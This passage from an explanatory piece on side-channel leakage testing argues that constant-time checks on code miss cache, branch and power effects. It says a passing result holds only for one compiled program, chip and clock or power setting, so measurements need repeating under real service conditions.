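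But the code doesn't show everything the chip does. Tyvodar and colleagues warn that memory alignment, caches and branch prediction can change how long the same instructions take. Casalino and colleagues could discover only by measurement that a weight leaked during the next multiplication, because nothing in the instructions they ran showed it.

A pass therefore applies to one compiled program on one model of chip at one power setting. A new compiler may put a branch back, and a library may run different code on a processor with different features. Tyvodar and colleagues ran their chip at a fixed 84 MHz with interrupts disabled, which is suitable for finding differences in cycle counts. A data-centre chip tested with its clock locked and nothing else running could pass and then leak when a full load pushes it to its power limit. The tester has to repeat the measurements with the clock settings,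 batch sizes and power limit that the service will use.
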